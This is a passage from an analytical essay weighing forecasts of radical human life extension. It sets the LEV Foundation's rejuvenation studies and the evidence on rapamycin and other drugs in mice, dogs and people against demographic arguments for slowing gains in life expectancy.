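The mice received the last three treatments only at the start. Telomerase, which rebuilds telomeres, is an odd choice given that the 2004 plan proposed to fight cancer by removing cells' ability to rebuild them.

In May 2024, LEV Foundation (2024) published promising interim results. Survival fell to 45% at 973 days of age among female mice given all four treatments, and at 816 days among untreated females. Measured from the start of the study, when the mice were 578 days old, the treated females took 1.66 times as long to reach 45% survival. The ratio for males, measured at 65% survival, was 1.50. The target was 2.

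The female figure may overstate the treatment's effect. More than half of the untreated females had died before 27 months, well short of the 30-month average lifespan that the definition requires. If control mice die early because of their housing or handling, a drug can appear effective by correcting that problem without doing much about ageing.

By the end the results were less impressive. More of the treated mice survived into old age, but the oldest ones did not live much longer than the oldest untreated mice. Females given only rapamycin, the one treatment of the four that doesn't repair damage, did almost as well as females given all four. Males given all four did better than males given only rapamycin for most of the study, but the last three males on rapamycin alone outlived every male on the full combination. The senolytic alone gave no significant benefit, probably because the gut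 broke the drug down. De Grey called the study a "qualified win" but acknowledged, in a LEV Foundation update (2025), that it had achieved only about as much life extension as researchers have been getting from calorie restriction for decades.

Female mice that received every treatment except rapamycin had almost the same median lifespan as those that received all four treatments, according to an end-of-year update from LEV Foundation (2024). But the survivors then died off quickly, and the last of them died at about the same age as the last untreated mouse. The survival curves fit two explanations. De Grey thinks the repairs worked but wore off after about a year, and that repeating them every six to nine months would help. Yabluchanskiy (2026), in *In the Footsteps of "Robust Mouse Rejuvenation"*, suspects that the species has a biological limit on lifespan that the treatments didn't affect,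 and predicts that repeated doses will leave the maximum lifespan roughly unchanged.

A second study, RMR2, should help to separate them. LEV Foundation's *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* page for the study describes 2,000 mice, eight new treatments, including partial reprogramming, and 20 combinations. Some repairs would be given repeatedly, and every treated group would receive rapamycin. RMR2 would still not test the full 2004 list. Several of the eight treatments adjust the body's signals or slow the build-up of damage, and none is a drug for breaking cross-links or a vaccine for clearing amyloid. If RMR2 fell short, de Grey could reasonably say the set was still incomplete.

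Other laboratories have had better results from combining drugs, though under different conditions. The Max Planck Society's *Live longer* (2025) reports that rapamycin and the cancer drug trametinib together extended mouse lifespan by about 30%, against 15–20% for rapamycin alone and 5–10% for trametinib alone. The study used more than 800 mice, but treatment began at six months, according to *A Drug Combo Increases Lifespan in Mice by Over 30%*. Mice are young adults at that age, so the result doesn't show what the combination could do for old animals.

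In a study in the journal Aging, a combination of the hormone oxytocin and a drug that blocks a growth signal extended the remaining life of frail old male mice by 73%. This gain equalled 14% of the median lifespan, because the mice had little time left when treatment began. Females did not live significantly longer.

### From a mouse to 2040

De Grey now gives at least a 50% chance of reaching escape velocity by 2040, whereas in March 2021 he gave a 50% chance by 2036. According to Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans* (2024), he expects the first therapies that add a few decades of healthy life to arrive at that point, giving older people enough time to benefit from the next ones.

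The forecast depends on politics as well as biology. In *The Mouse That Could Change Everything*, de Grey says that scientists avoid giving dates because a rash public statement can lose them a grant. He argues that doubling the remaining lifespan of mice would make it safe for them to speak. Famous broadcasters would then repeat what they said, voters would demand action, and governments would pay for a war on ageing as large as the response to COVID. He calls the government response the most certain step.

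Suppose de Grey's forecast needs four things: money for the mouse study, success in mice, a huge public response, and human therapies that work in time. For all four to have a 50% chance of happening, each needs about an 84% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened. Escape velocity could also come by some other route, which would ease the requirement, but de Grey's reasons for expecting it by 2040 depend mostly on the mouse study. He admitted to CBN that the results so far were not impressive enough to change public policy.

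Money is already a problem for RMR2. The LEV Foundation puts the study's cost at about $5 million, a small fraction of what de Grey asked for in 2004, and first planned to start it in the second half of 2025. By December of that year, *Progress at LEVF* (2025) expected the main phase to begin around the middle of 2026 and to give significant results in 2028. The foundation's later appeal, *RMR2 searching for synergies in rejuvenation biotechnology*, lists $630,000 in donations and describes the study as only now entering its pilot phase. RMR1 took about two years from first treatment to last death, so if RMR2's main phase began in 2027, it would finish in about 2029.

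Even a success in 2028 would leave only 12 years to develop the therapy for people. The foundation accepts that a therapy that works in old mice would need substantial changes before patients could receive it. De Grey (2006), in *Modest and dramatic human life extension*, guessed that the move from mice to people "might be only a couple of decades", which would now put a human therapy in the late 2040s. He can reply that spending on a wartime scale would speed up the work, and that researchers are already developing several of the repairs for human diseases. But the spending would have to begin almost at once, and some of the delay doesn't depend on money. Fight Aging!, which supports the repair strategy, warned in its 2024 article that nobody is likely to know what a given combination of therapies does to human lifespan until at least ten to twenty years after people start taking it.

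## The case for modest gains first: slowing ageing by a few years

Most geroscience researchers promise less than Kurzweil, Amodei or de Grey, and few will name a year. They think drugs can slow human ageing because drugs already slow it in mice, and they expect the first success to give people a few more healthy years. Beyond that, they say, the timing depends on discoveries and funding that nobody can forecast.

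Nir Barzilai directs the Institute for Aging Research at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine and leads the campaign for the TAME trial. In October 2024 he told Fortune that he could not predict how long people will live. *Will you live to 150?* (Mikhail 2024) reports that he put today's maximum lifespan at around 115 years and said progress "depends how fast funding can accelerate it". Evelyne Bischof, a doctor in the same article, was bolder and thought people now under 50 could probably expect to reach 100.

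Brian Kennedy, a biochemist at the National University of Singapore, and Matt Kaeberlein, a biologist who helped found the Dog Aging Project, discussed escape velocity with de Grey on Kaeberlein's podcast. According to Live Forever Club's *A Geroscience Roundtable*, de Grey expected it within decades, while Kennedy and Kaeberlein said the timing would depend on funding, breakthroughs and public support.

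Steven Austad of the University of Alabama at Birmingham has bet that someone alive in 2000 will reach 150, but that bet runs until 2150. Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026), in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, give no date for a human treatment. They expect results from dogs and marmosets taking rapamycin within a few years, but they think proving a drug's effect in ageing people would take decades and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

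### What the drugs do in mice

The best evidence comes from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging funds. Three laboratories separately test each drug in male and female mice of mixed genetic background and publish the failures too. Austad and colleagues count 14 drugs or combinations that have lengthened life, eight by at least 12%. Only about 15% of candidates succeed at the first dose tested.

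Rapamycin did best of the single drugs, raising median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females. Combining it with acarbose, a diabetes drug, raised median lifespan by 29% in males. Nine of the 14 treatments worked only in males, and nobody is sure why.

Most of the successful drugs also work when mice first take them in late middle age, at 16 to 20 months. This weakens one argument for damage repair, because if ageing were only accumulated damage, slowing it so late should achieve little. But starting late does reduce the benefit. Lamming (2026), in *Bench to bedside*, lists gains of 11% in males and 15% in females when rapamycin began at 20 months, about half the gains from the same dose begun at nine months.

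Large percentages can also come from sickly control animals. The biggest gain in Lamming's list is 43%, in a study whose untreated males lived a median of 509 days. The treated males therefore lived a median of about 728 days, which is less than untreated males lived in most of the other studies.

About 80% of the programme's mice die of cancer, compared with roughly 20% of Americans, so a drug that only prevented cancer would look like a drug against ageing. As evidence of broader effects, Austad and colleagues point to examinations of mice at 22 months, in which rapamycin reduced nine of ten age-related tissue changes, including some in the heart and tendons. Only five of the reductions were statistically significant. Lamming, who studies rapamycin, is more cautious because a detailed study in another strain concluded that the drug mainly affected cancer and did not change the rate of ageing.

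### Do the gains shrink in longer-lived animals?

Calorie restriction allows the best comparison between species, because researchers have kept rodents, dogs and monkeys on reduced diets for most of their lives. It can lengthen rodents' lives by 30–50%, according to *Interventions to Slow Aging in Humans* (Longo, Antebi and colleagues, 2015). When the pet-food company Purina fed Labradors 25% less than their littermates, the restricted dogs lived a median of 13.0 years instead of 11.2, a gain of 16%. In two long studies of rhesus monkeys, restricted animals lived longer only in the one with heavier control animals, so some of the benefit may have come from avoiding excess weight.

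One proposed explanation is evolutionary. Hungry animals seem to put off breeding and maintain their bodies until food returns. A bad season is a large part of a mouse's life but a tiny part of a human's, so humans were unlikely to evolve a response that adds decades to life. If this is right, drugs that imitate hunger should also do less for people than for mice.

Results in marmosets, which are small monkeys, don't clearly fit that pattern. Researchers gave 66 middle-aged marmosets either rapamycin or a control, and the treated ones lived about 15% longer, according to preliminary results that Lamming cites. That is less than the best result in mice, but at least as much as mice gained when they started treatment late. The full study is still unpublished.

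### What a seven-year delay would do

In 2006 the demographer Jay Olshansky and three colleagues, including Richard Miller, proposed that the field aim to delay all the diseases of ageing by about seven years. Even a delay this short would greatly reduce death rates.

Death rates double about every eight years of age, so a person whose body is seven years younger than is usual for their age has 2^(−7/8), or about 55%, of the usual risk of dying. Of 1,000 such American men who reach 80, about 27 would die in the next year instead of 50. New cases of any disease whose rate doubles as quickly with age would fall by about 45% at each age. The rate of new dementia cases doubles roughly every five years of age, so it would fall by about 62%.

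People would still get these diseases, only later. A 50-year-old man would have the risks of a 43-year-old today, and his remaining life expectancy would rise from about 31 years to 37.

Progress against single diseases adds less to life expectancy than slowing ageing would, because someone who survives a heart attack can still die of cancer or dementia soon afterwards. Between 2000 and 2019, age-adjusted American death rates fell by 37% for heart disease and 27% for cancer, but Austad and colleagues note that life expectancy rose by only 1.9 years. Rising deaths from drug overdoses also held it back.

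A drug would deliver the seven years gradually. If it made the body age 20% more slowly from the age of 50, the delay would grow by one year in every five and reach seven years at 85. At 60 the delay would be two years, and the risk of death would be 16% lower than usual. Such a drug would add about five years to the average 50-year-old man's life.

Whether the extra years would be healthy is less certain than the arithmetic. Austad and colleagues know of no case in mammals where a treatment lengthened life without also lengthening the healthy part of it. But laboratories have to put down animals that are visibly suffering, so these experiments can't show whether treatment prolongs the final illness.

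### Dogs may get the first approved drug

Pet dogs share people's homes and many of their diseases, and they age several times faster. The San Francisco company Loyal is seeking FDA approval for a drug to extend dogs' lifespans, which would be the first such approval for any species.

Loyal is using a route called expanded conditional approval, which exists only for animal drugs. The company has to prove that its drug is safe and can be manufactured reliably, but it only has to show a "reasonable expectation" that the drug works. Vets can then prescribe the drug while the company finishes the trial needed for full approval.

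In November 2023 Loyal announced that the FDA had accepted this expectation for LOY-001, an injection for large dogs that acts against IGF-1, a growth signal the company believes shortens their lives. Loyal's lead drug is now LOY-002, a daily pill meant to correct metabolic problems in dogs aged ten and over. The FDA accepted the effectiveness section of the drug's application in February 2025 and the safety section in January 2026, according to Loyal (2026), so only the manufacturing section remains.

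The STAY trial, which compares LOY-002 with a placebo, enrolled 1,300 dogs at 70 clinics. Loyal chose old dogs so that a four-year study could show a difference in lifespan, according to its *The first longevity drugs for your dog*. Enrolment ended in July 2025, so if every dog is followed for four years, the last results will come in mid-2029. A conditional approval could therefore come well before anyone knows whether the drug lengthens dogs' lives.

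Loyal has already pushed back some of its dates. Vet Candy's *What to know about anti-aging medication in development that could help dogs* (2023) gave 2026 for LOY-001, and the company now expects 2027. In mid-2025 Loyal told vets they might be able to prescribe LOY-002 in 2026, but by January it was planning to apply in 2027. Loyal also gives 2027 for LOY-003, a pill for large dogs, although the November announcement *Argenta und Loyal geben Partnerschaft zur Weiterentwicklung von LOY-003 bekannt* (2026) describes that drug as still in early development.

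The Dog Aging Project is testing rapamycin in a separate trial, TRIAD. Healthy middle-aged dogs weighing 20 to 55 kilograms get the drug or a placebo once a week. The researchers planned to enrol 580 dogs, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 9% change in lifespan, but had enrolled only 158 as of 2025. There are no lifespan results yet. An earlier six-month trial found no significant side effects, but it included only 17 dogs (Barnett, Wesselowski and colleagues, 2023, *A masked, placebo-controlled, randomized clinical trial evaluating safety*). Graves (2026), in *Why do some dogs stay healthy well into their golden years?*, reports that the project has a new award of nearly $29 million.

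### What trials in people have found

No trial has tested whether rapamycin or a similar drug lengthens human life. The existing trials are short and measure narrower effects, and their results are mixed, according to Lamming's review.

The most encouraging results concern the immune system. Joan Mannick and her colleagues gave people aged 65 and over low doses of everolimus, a close relative of rapamycin, for six weeks. Two weeks after stopping, the volunteers responded better to a flu vaccine than people who had taken a placebo. A second trial also found fewer infections. But a related drug, given for 16 weeks, reduced laboratory-confirmed infections without reducing the number of people who developed symptoms.

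PEARL, a 48-week placebo-controlled trial of weekly rapamycin, failed on its main measure, fat around the internal organs. Women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain. The capsules delivered only about a third of the intended dose, so the trial is weak evidence of what a full dose would do.

In a trial of 40 inactive adults, researchers expected rapamycin to increase the benefits of a 13-week exercise programme, but the people taking it improved less on a test of standing up from a chair. One of them developed pneumonia.

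In one of the larger trials now planned, the University of Texas Health Science Center at San Antonio will give 726 people aged 60 to 65 rapamycin, a placebo or one of two diabetes drugs, dapagliflozin and semaglutide, and follow them for at least a year. The trial's main measure is "intrinsic capacity", a combination of physical and mental abilities. Success would be the best evidence so far that a drug can keep ageing people in better condition, but a year is too short to show that it delays death.

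At least 18,000 people already take rapamycin on a private prescription. Their experience can't show whether the drug slows ageing, because there is no placebo group and people who had bad side effects have probably stopped taking it.

### Eleven years after "Are We Ready?"

In October 2013, experts on ageing met in Erice, Sicily, to decide whether the field was ready to test treatments in people. Longo and 29 colleagues, including Barzilai, Kennedy and David Sinclair, wrote the resulting paper. They agreed that many treatments can slow ageing, that slowing it usually delays several diseases, and that cautious human testing should begin. They set no dates, but they voted for six strategies, so readers can check their judgement.

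| Strategy chosen in the 2015 paper | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blocking growth hormone or IGF-1 | Loyal is developing two such drugs for large dogs |
| Low-protein and fasting-like diets | More evidence in rodents; none on human lifespan |
| Blocking the TOR pathway, as rapamycin does | The most repeatable drug result in mice; small, mixed trials in people |
| Acting on sirtuins, a family of proteins, or giving spermidine | Nicotinamide riboside, meant to boost sirtuins, failed in the Interventions Testing Program |
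| Reducing inflammation | Canakinumab cut heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by 15% in a 2017 trial, but not deaths overall |
| Long-term metformin | Failed alone in the same mouse programme; TAME still lacks funding |

The experts were right about rapamycin in mice but too hopeful about metformin, and none of the six strategies has become an approved treatment for human ageing. Much of the delay is due to a lack of trials, so the record doesn't show that the strategies would fail in people.

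The 2015 paper also called for biomarkers that could predict long-term effects, and researchers are still looking for them. Austad and colleagues describe a computer model that uses a mouse's blood to estimate how much a treatment will lengthen its life. In males, the model correctly identified each of five effective treatments, even when its training data excluded that treatment. But it also wrongly predicted that two drugs would lengthen females' lives.

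### Objections from both sides

Supporters of damage repair, including Fight Aging!, have long argued that research on drugs like metformin and rapamycin takes money and talent from work that could achieve far more. A single seven-year delay would fall short of escape velocity, which would require gaining another seven years every seven years.

Geroscientists can point to disappointing results from repair treatments so far. In the LEV Foundation's own study, three of them added little to rapamycin in female mice. In the Interventions Testing Program, fisetin, a supposed senolytic, neither extended the lives of mice nor reduced their senescent cells. Austad and colleagues also criticise the "hallmarks of ageing", a popular list of ageing processes, for encouraging people to treat each process as a separate part that medicine can fix. They argue that the body's systems are too closely connected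 for that, an objection that would also apply to de Grey's seven categories. Better repairs may still work, but these problems explain why geroscientists want to test the drugs they already have.

The opposite objection is that even a small gain is unproven in people, and healthy people have more to lose from a drug's side effects. Rapamycin can raise blood sugar and cholesterol, and it suppresses the immune system. One New York doctor who prescribed it to about 1,500 patients believed it roughly doubled their risk of bacterial infections.

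The drug that slows ageing by 20% from the age of 50 would have to be very safe, because it would prevent few deaths at first. About 9.5 of every 1,000 American men aged 60 die within a year, and the drug would prevent about 1.5 of those deaths. A side effect that killed two in 1,000 would more than cancel the benefit. By 80 the drug would prevent about 20 deaths per 1,000 each year, but only in men who had taken it for 30 years, and nobody has tested any of these drugs in healthy people for that long.

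## The case against this century: what death rates show

Jay Olshansky, one of the four researchers who proposed the seven-year delay, also makes the best-known case against large gains in life expectancy this century. He supports geroscience and wants drugs that slow ageing. But in October 2024 he and three colleagues argued in *Nature Aging* that radical life extension by 2100 was implausible because death rates among old people have been falling too slowly.

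Researchers studied eight countries with very high life expectancy (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), plus Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy gains have slowed markedly since 1990, according to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article from the non-profit Lifespan.io. In the United States, gains had almost stopped even before COVID.

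The four researchers count a rise in life expectancy of about 0.3 years per year, or three years per decade, as radical life extension. This is a low threshold, since some demographers around 2000 expected that pace to continue. Nir Barzilai, who leads the TAME campaign, reserves the term for lives beyond 150 in Gizmodo's *Will the Average Human Life Expectancy Ever Reach 100?*. Three years per decade is far below escape velocity, but it would add 24 years between 2019 and 2100, close to the 25-year gain in the Metaculus question.

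From 1990 to 2019, death rates at ages 65 and over fell by an average of 30.2% in the longest-lived populations. If they fell by the same percentage over the next three decades, life expectancy at birth would rise by 2.5 years, according to the summary in Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century*. A rise of three years per decade would add about nine years over the same period.

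The formula for American men quoted earlier gives a similar result. A 30.2% cut in death rates from age 65 would give a 65-year-old man about 3.2 more years. Under the formula only 84% of men live to 65, so life expectancy at birth would rise by about 2.7 years. A cut of that size gives an old person the death risk of someone about four years younger. Three decades of better medicine and healthier habits therefore achieved a little over half of the seven-year delay that Olshansky hopes to get from slowing ageing.

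The researchers also responded to a popular prediction that most children born this century will live to 100. They put the chance at 5.1% for women and 1.8% for men, on average across the populations they studied. Even in Hong Kong, where the chance was highest, it was 12.8% for women and 4.4% for men.

### Why each extra year gets harder

Olshansky's argument goes back to the late 1980s. In a webinar held by the American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR), he explained that he had worked out how low death rates would have to go to produce a given life expectancy. The usual approach was to estimate how low they could go.

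The answer depends on life-table entropy, which measures how strongly life expectancy responds to a change in death rates. *Evaluating Premature Mortality in Bangladesh During the COVID‐19 Pandemic* describes it as an elasticity, roughly the percentage by which life expectancy rises when death rates at every age fall by 1%. Demographers calculate it by averaging how many more years people could have expected to live at the age they died, then dividing that average by life expectancy.

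Entropy is high when many people die young, because preventing an early death adds decades of life. If everybody died at exactly 85, entropy would be zero. Under the formula for American men it is about 0.15, so a 10% cut in death rates at every age adds about 1.2 years. If one in five babies also died in infancy, as happened in many countries in the past, the same cut would add 2.4 years, because it would save some of those babies. Countries where nearly all children already survive can't make that gain again.

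The cuts also compound, because under the American formula each additional year of life expectancy requires cutting the remaining death rates by about 8%. The formula leaves out many deaths in childhood and youth, so its starting life expectancy of about 79 is a little above the real figure for American men.

| Life expectancy under the formula (about 79 before any cut) | Cut in death rates needed at every age |
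|---|---|
| 80 | 8% |
| 85 | 40% |
| 90 | 61% |
| 100 | 83% |
| 110 | 93% |

Olshansky told Gizmodo that a life expectancy of 100 would require death rates to fall by over 80%, which agrees with the table. His team also estimated how far death rates would have to fall to add one year to life expectancy in populations that are already long-lived. Going from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut for men, and going from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut for women. Women's deaths are concentrated at older ages, so postponing one gains less time. But 20.3% is surprisingly high, because a simple exponential curve would give that figure only if death rates doubled every three years of age, and they actually take more than six. The women's figure may include some other difference, such as a starting point below 88.

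Olshansky concludes that gains in life expectancy "must" slow down as more people survive to the ages at which ageing itself kills them. Gavrilova and Gavrilov (2025), in *The Compensation Effect of Mortality*, give some support to this view. Populations with low death rates in early adulthood tend to have rates that rise faster with age, so the differences between countries shrink with age and, in industrialised countries, disappear at about 95 to 100. Researchers estimated the same age more than thirty years ago, and it has not moved even though medicine has greatly reduced deaths at younger ages.

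### The limits that people outlived

Earlier experts also proposed limits to life expectancy, and most were soon exceeded. A 1928 calculation, cited by William Faloon in Life Extension Magazine, put the maximum at 64.75 years. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that the highest national life expectancy had risen by three months a year for 160 years. They argued that when a country's gains seemed to level off, it was usually because the country had been catching up with the leader or had fallen behind. The limits proposed between 1928 and 1990 were exceeded after an average of five years.

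This record is a good reason to distrust claims that life expectancy has reached its maximum. It is a weaker argument against Olshansky, whose estimate has held up much longer. In 1990 he and his colleagues put the practical limit at about 85 years, or 88 for women and 82 for men. Japan's life expectancy was still only about 84 in 2019. Also, much of the rise past the earlier limits came from fewer deaths among children and younger adults. Later researchers found that the 160-year rise was less steady than it had looked, partly because some early figures, from Norway and New Zealand, were unreliable.

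If a biological limit were causing the slowdown, the slowdown should appear first where people live longest. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, looked for this pattern in 450 regions of Western Europe with about 400 million people. The table shows the average yearly gain in life expectancy, in days.

| Regions, by life expectancy | Men, 1992–99 | Men, 2010–19 | Women, 1992–99 | Women, 2010–19 |
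|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest tenth | 90 | 77 | 60 | 44 |
| All regions | 101 | 65 | 72 | 40 |
| Lowest tenth | 129 | 59 | 94 | 39 |

Progress slowed most in the regions at the bottom, although they had the most room to improve. Bonnet and colleagues link the slowdown to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which became more common in large parts of Germany and France. Those ages are well below any plausible biological limit, so ordinary medicine and public health may be able to reverse much of the slowdown.

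Even so, the leading regions offer little support for large gains. Women's life expectancy there rose about half as fast as Oeppen and Vaupel's quarter of a year (91 days) per year. Neither sex reached the 110 days a year that Olshansky's team would call radical.

### Forecasts for people already born

Most of these figures are based on the death rates of a single year. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) instead estimates how long people born in each year from 1939 to 2000 will live, using six forecasting methods and data from 23 rich countries.

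For people born between 1900 and 1938, average lifespan in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The six methods forecast a rise of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, which is 37% to 52% slower. Under these forecasts, people born in any of the years studied would live to less than 100 on average.

Forecasts of this kind have often been too low, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are now mostly known. Some methods underestimated the gains in life expectancy. The one with the smallest average error, about four months, still forecast that gains would slow by 37% for the later generations.

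The slowdown comes mostly from smaller improvements in survival at young ages. In Switzerland, ages under five account for 54% of it, and all ages under 20 for 70%. Everyone in the study had already passed those ages, so future treatments cannot change that part. When the researchers doubled the future improvement in death rates, the Swiss gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still below the old pace.

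A treatment that slowed ageing could make the improvement much more than twice as large. Most people born in 2000 will die after they turn 60 in 2060, so the forecast for them assumes that medicine will keep improving roughly as it does now for another half-century or more.

### How old could the oldest person get?

The record lifespan will probably rise even without new treatments. Pearce and Raftery (2021), in *Probabilistic forecasting of maximum human lifespan by 2100 using Bayesian population projections*, estimate a greater than 99% chance that someone will break Jeanne Calment's record of 122 years by 2100. They give an 89% chance that someone will reach 126, 44% for 128 and 13% for 130.

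Their forecast relies on the finding that the risk of death seems to stop rising at about 110. From then on, a person has a slightly less than even chance of surviving each year, so someone aged 110 has only about a 1 in 2.3 million chance of reaching 130. But the number of people who reach 110 will grow quickly as larger generations age, and the more people who do, the longer the oldest of them is likely to live. The published odds correspond to roughly 300,000 people reaching 110 by the end of the century.

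A new record of 126 would therefore be poor evidence that medicine had begun to control ageing. Someone reaching 150 would be much stronger evidence, because by the same calculation a 110-year-old's chance of living that long is about 1 in 5 trillion. Steven Austad, who has bet Olshansky that someone already born will reach 150, agrees that this would take a breakthrough in geroscience.

### A ceiling from DNA mutations

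*Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues, 2026) models how long people could live if medicine removed every cause of ageing except the random changes that build up in the DNA of the body's cells. It was published in June and widely reported in July.

The researchers began with imaginary people who don't age and always have the death risk of a 30-year-old in Switzerland. Accidents and other misfortunes would still kill them, but half would live for more than 1,750 years. The researchers then estimated how often a new mutation kills a cell. In their model, about 0.24% of neurons and 0.26% of heart muscle cells die each year, and the body does not replace them. When too few cells remain, the organ fails and the person dies. A typical brain fails after 198 years, when it has lost about 38% of its neurons.

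In the model, the liver lasts for tens of thousands of years because healthy cells divide and replace dead ones, so the brain and heart set the limit on lifespan. With the brain, heart, liver and airways combined, the median lifespan is 156 years if the organs fail independently, and between 146 and 194 depending on how their failures are linked. The age that only one person in 100,000 would outlive is between 210 and 557.

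The range of 146 to 194 reflects only the links between organs, so it makes the result look more precise than it is. The chance that a mutation kills a cell is much harder to measure, and the predicted lifespans vary by a factor of ten or more across its plausible values. Efimov and colleagues used a value near the top. If the true value is lower, the ceiling could be far higher.

Several omissions have the opposite effect. The model assumes that the immune system destroys every cell that becomes cancerous through accumulated mutations. It also ignores mutations that damage a cell without killing it, and mutant cells that multiply and crowd out healthy ones. But it also rules out transplants, replacement neurons and any treatment that lowers the mutation rate. Dmitrii Kriukov, who led the work, called the maximum lifespans "not a verdict of inevitability" (Starr, 2026, *Ultimate Limit of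 The Human Lifespan May Be Identified, Study Suggests*).

The researchers write that their figures fall well short of optimistic projections of escape velocity. But medicine could reach escape velocity decades before anyone approached the ceiling, since a person who is 60 in 2040 would not turn 156 until 2136. The result is a bigger problem for de Grey's theory, because he counts mutations in the cell nucleus only where they cause cancer. If the model is right, his list needs an eighth repair, though it might not be urgent until people were living well past 100.

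### Can past death rates rule out a new kind of treatment?

The 2024 study is strong evidence about what happens if medicine keeps treating one disease at a time. It concludes that radical life extension will remain implausible until it becomes possible to slow biological ageing, but it contains no estimate of how likely that is. According to the study, treatments that slow ageing could raise life expectancy, and the limits it describes are "not brick walls for longevity".

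De Grey accepts the data but objects to the title, which calls radical life extension implausible for the whole century. He told Lifespan.io that the article gives solid evidence that large gains need breakthroughs, but then calls those breakthroughs implausible: "No basis for such an assertion is given." He is right about the logic, because death rates from 1990 to 2019 cannot show what a drug that slows ageing would do when nobody in the data had taken one.

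Olshansky told Gizmodo that a life expectancy of 100 "cannot happen in this century for any national population", even with drugs that slow ageing. He said that death rates would have to fall by over 80%, that developing and testing the drugs would take time, and that many people might not get them. He added that even if a drug that let everyone live to 120 arrived today, nobody could quickly prove its effect on life expectancy.

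The last point is about proof, but a drug can save lives before anyone has measured its full effect. Life expectancy would reach 100 in the first year that death rates were low enough, long before anyone had lived the extra decades.

His other points are stronger, but "cannot" still seems too confident. Under the formula for American men, death rates at every age would have to fall by about 2.4% a year for life expectancy to reach 100 by 2100. That is roughly twice as fast as old-age death rates fell in the longest-lived countries between 1990 and 2019. Sustaining that doubled pace until 2100 would be very hard with present methods. To reach the same life expectancy, treatments would have to delay ageing by about 21 years, three times the seven years that Olshansky proposed as a goal.

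Fight Aging! replies that seventy years is a long time in medicine, and that companies began trying to treat ageing only about a decade ago. Even if measuring a therapy's effect on lifespan took 20 years or more, researchers would still have decades to develop it. *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (Blagosklonny, 2021) points out that treatments that slow ageing do extend animals' maximum lifespan. Austad told the AFAR webinar that two and a half years used to seem very old for a mouse, and that researchers can now produce mice that live four and a half years.

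These replies show that a breakthrough this century is possible, not that it is likely, and they give even weaker support for one in the 2030s. Preston Estep, who led the best-received challenge to de Grey in 2006, now thinks only superhuman AI could raise the maximum human lifespan. Barzilai thinks medicine will probably raise it one day, though not in his lifetime.

The slowdown is stronger evidence against Kurzweil's forecast than against de Grey's. Kurzweil's date depends on the yearly gain continuing to grow, but the average gain across Western Europe has roughly halved since the 1990s. De Grey expects no early change in death rates, so flat rates today fit his theory as well as Olshansky's.

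The kind of treatment also determines how late it could arrive and still prove Olshansky wrong. A drug that only slows ageing and has to be started in middle age would need to be in wide use by about 2060 to have its full effect on death rates at the end of the century, because people who are 90 in 2100 will be 50 in 2060. A treatment that reversed damage in people who are already old could come decades later.

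## What surveys, forecasting platforms and wagers show

Most of the dates cited so far come from people known for strong views on ageing, so they don't show what a typical researcher expects. A good survey could show this, but few surveys of ageing researchers ask for dates, and no recent one seems to have asked directly when ageing will be treatable. The RAND Corporation did ask this in a 1964 Delphi study. Forecasting platforms also ask for dates, but their questions are open to anyone and attract few forecasters.

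### Surveys of researchers

In the early 2000s, sixty gerontologists estimated the life expectancy of a person born in 2100. Their median answer was 100 years and their mean answer was 292. A few very large answers could produce this gap. The median and mean would be the same if 55 gerontologists had answered 100 and five had answered about 2,400, or if 48 had answered 100 and twelve had answered 1,060. The published averages therefore don't show how many of the sixty expected a breakthrough.

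Even the median answer, 100, is hard to interpret. If the gerontologists had the death rates of 2100 in mind, they predicted a life expectancy that Olshansky says cannot be reached this century. If they meant how long people born in 2100 will actually live, 100 is cautious, because most of those people would still be alive in 2180 and could benefit from any treatment researchers found before then.

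A more recent survey, *Disagreement on foundational principles of biological aging* (Gladyshev, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), collected 103 replies from people at a 2022 research conference, just over half of them professors or postdocs. The nearest thing to a dated question was a statement that average lifespan in developed countries would rise by at least ten years in the next twenty, or by 2042. Slightly more people agreed than disagreed; 28 disagreed and two strongly disagreed.

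Agreeing with that statement means expecting a gain of ten years in twenty, or half a year per year, well above the 0.3 that Olshansky's team counts as radical life extension. Under the formula for American men, death rates at every age would have to fall by more than half by 2042. That is over three times as fast as old-age death rates fell in the longest-lived countries between 1990 and 2019. Many ageing researchers therefore expect something that demographers see no sign of, although the professors were more doubtful than the students and postdocs.

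The replies also show why a survey about dates would be hard to run. About 30% of the respondents defined ageing as a loss of function, while others defined it as a build-up of damage or a rise in the risk of death. When asked when ageing starts, 22% chose the age of 20 and nearly half chose a point before birth. No answer to any question got a majority. A drug that made old people stronger without lengthening their lives would count as treating ageing under only some of these definitions, so two researchers who expected the same drug could give different dates.

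Recent expert panels have considered how to test treatments rather than when they will arrive. *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials* reports a Delphi study that asked 31 experts, 21 of whom had experience of getting drugs approved, what a trial should measure. Perri, French and colleagues (2024), in *An Expert Consensus Statement on Biomarkers of Aging*, sought agreement on which biomarkers to use. Agreement on either point could bring an approval forward.

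### Pension professionals and the public

Pension funds and insurers lose money if people live much longer than expected, so their staff have reason to take forecasts seriously. *Longevity expectations in the pension fund, insurance, and employee benefits industries* (Zhavoronkov, 2015) reports a survey of an international association of about 1,200 members, which received 100 usable replies.

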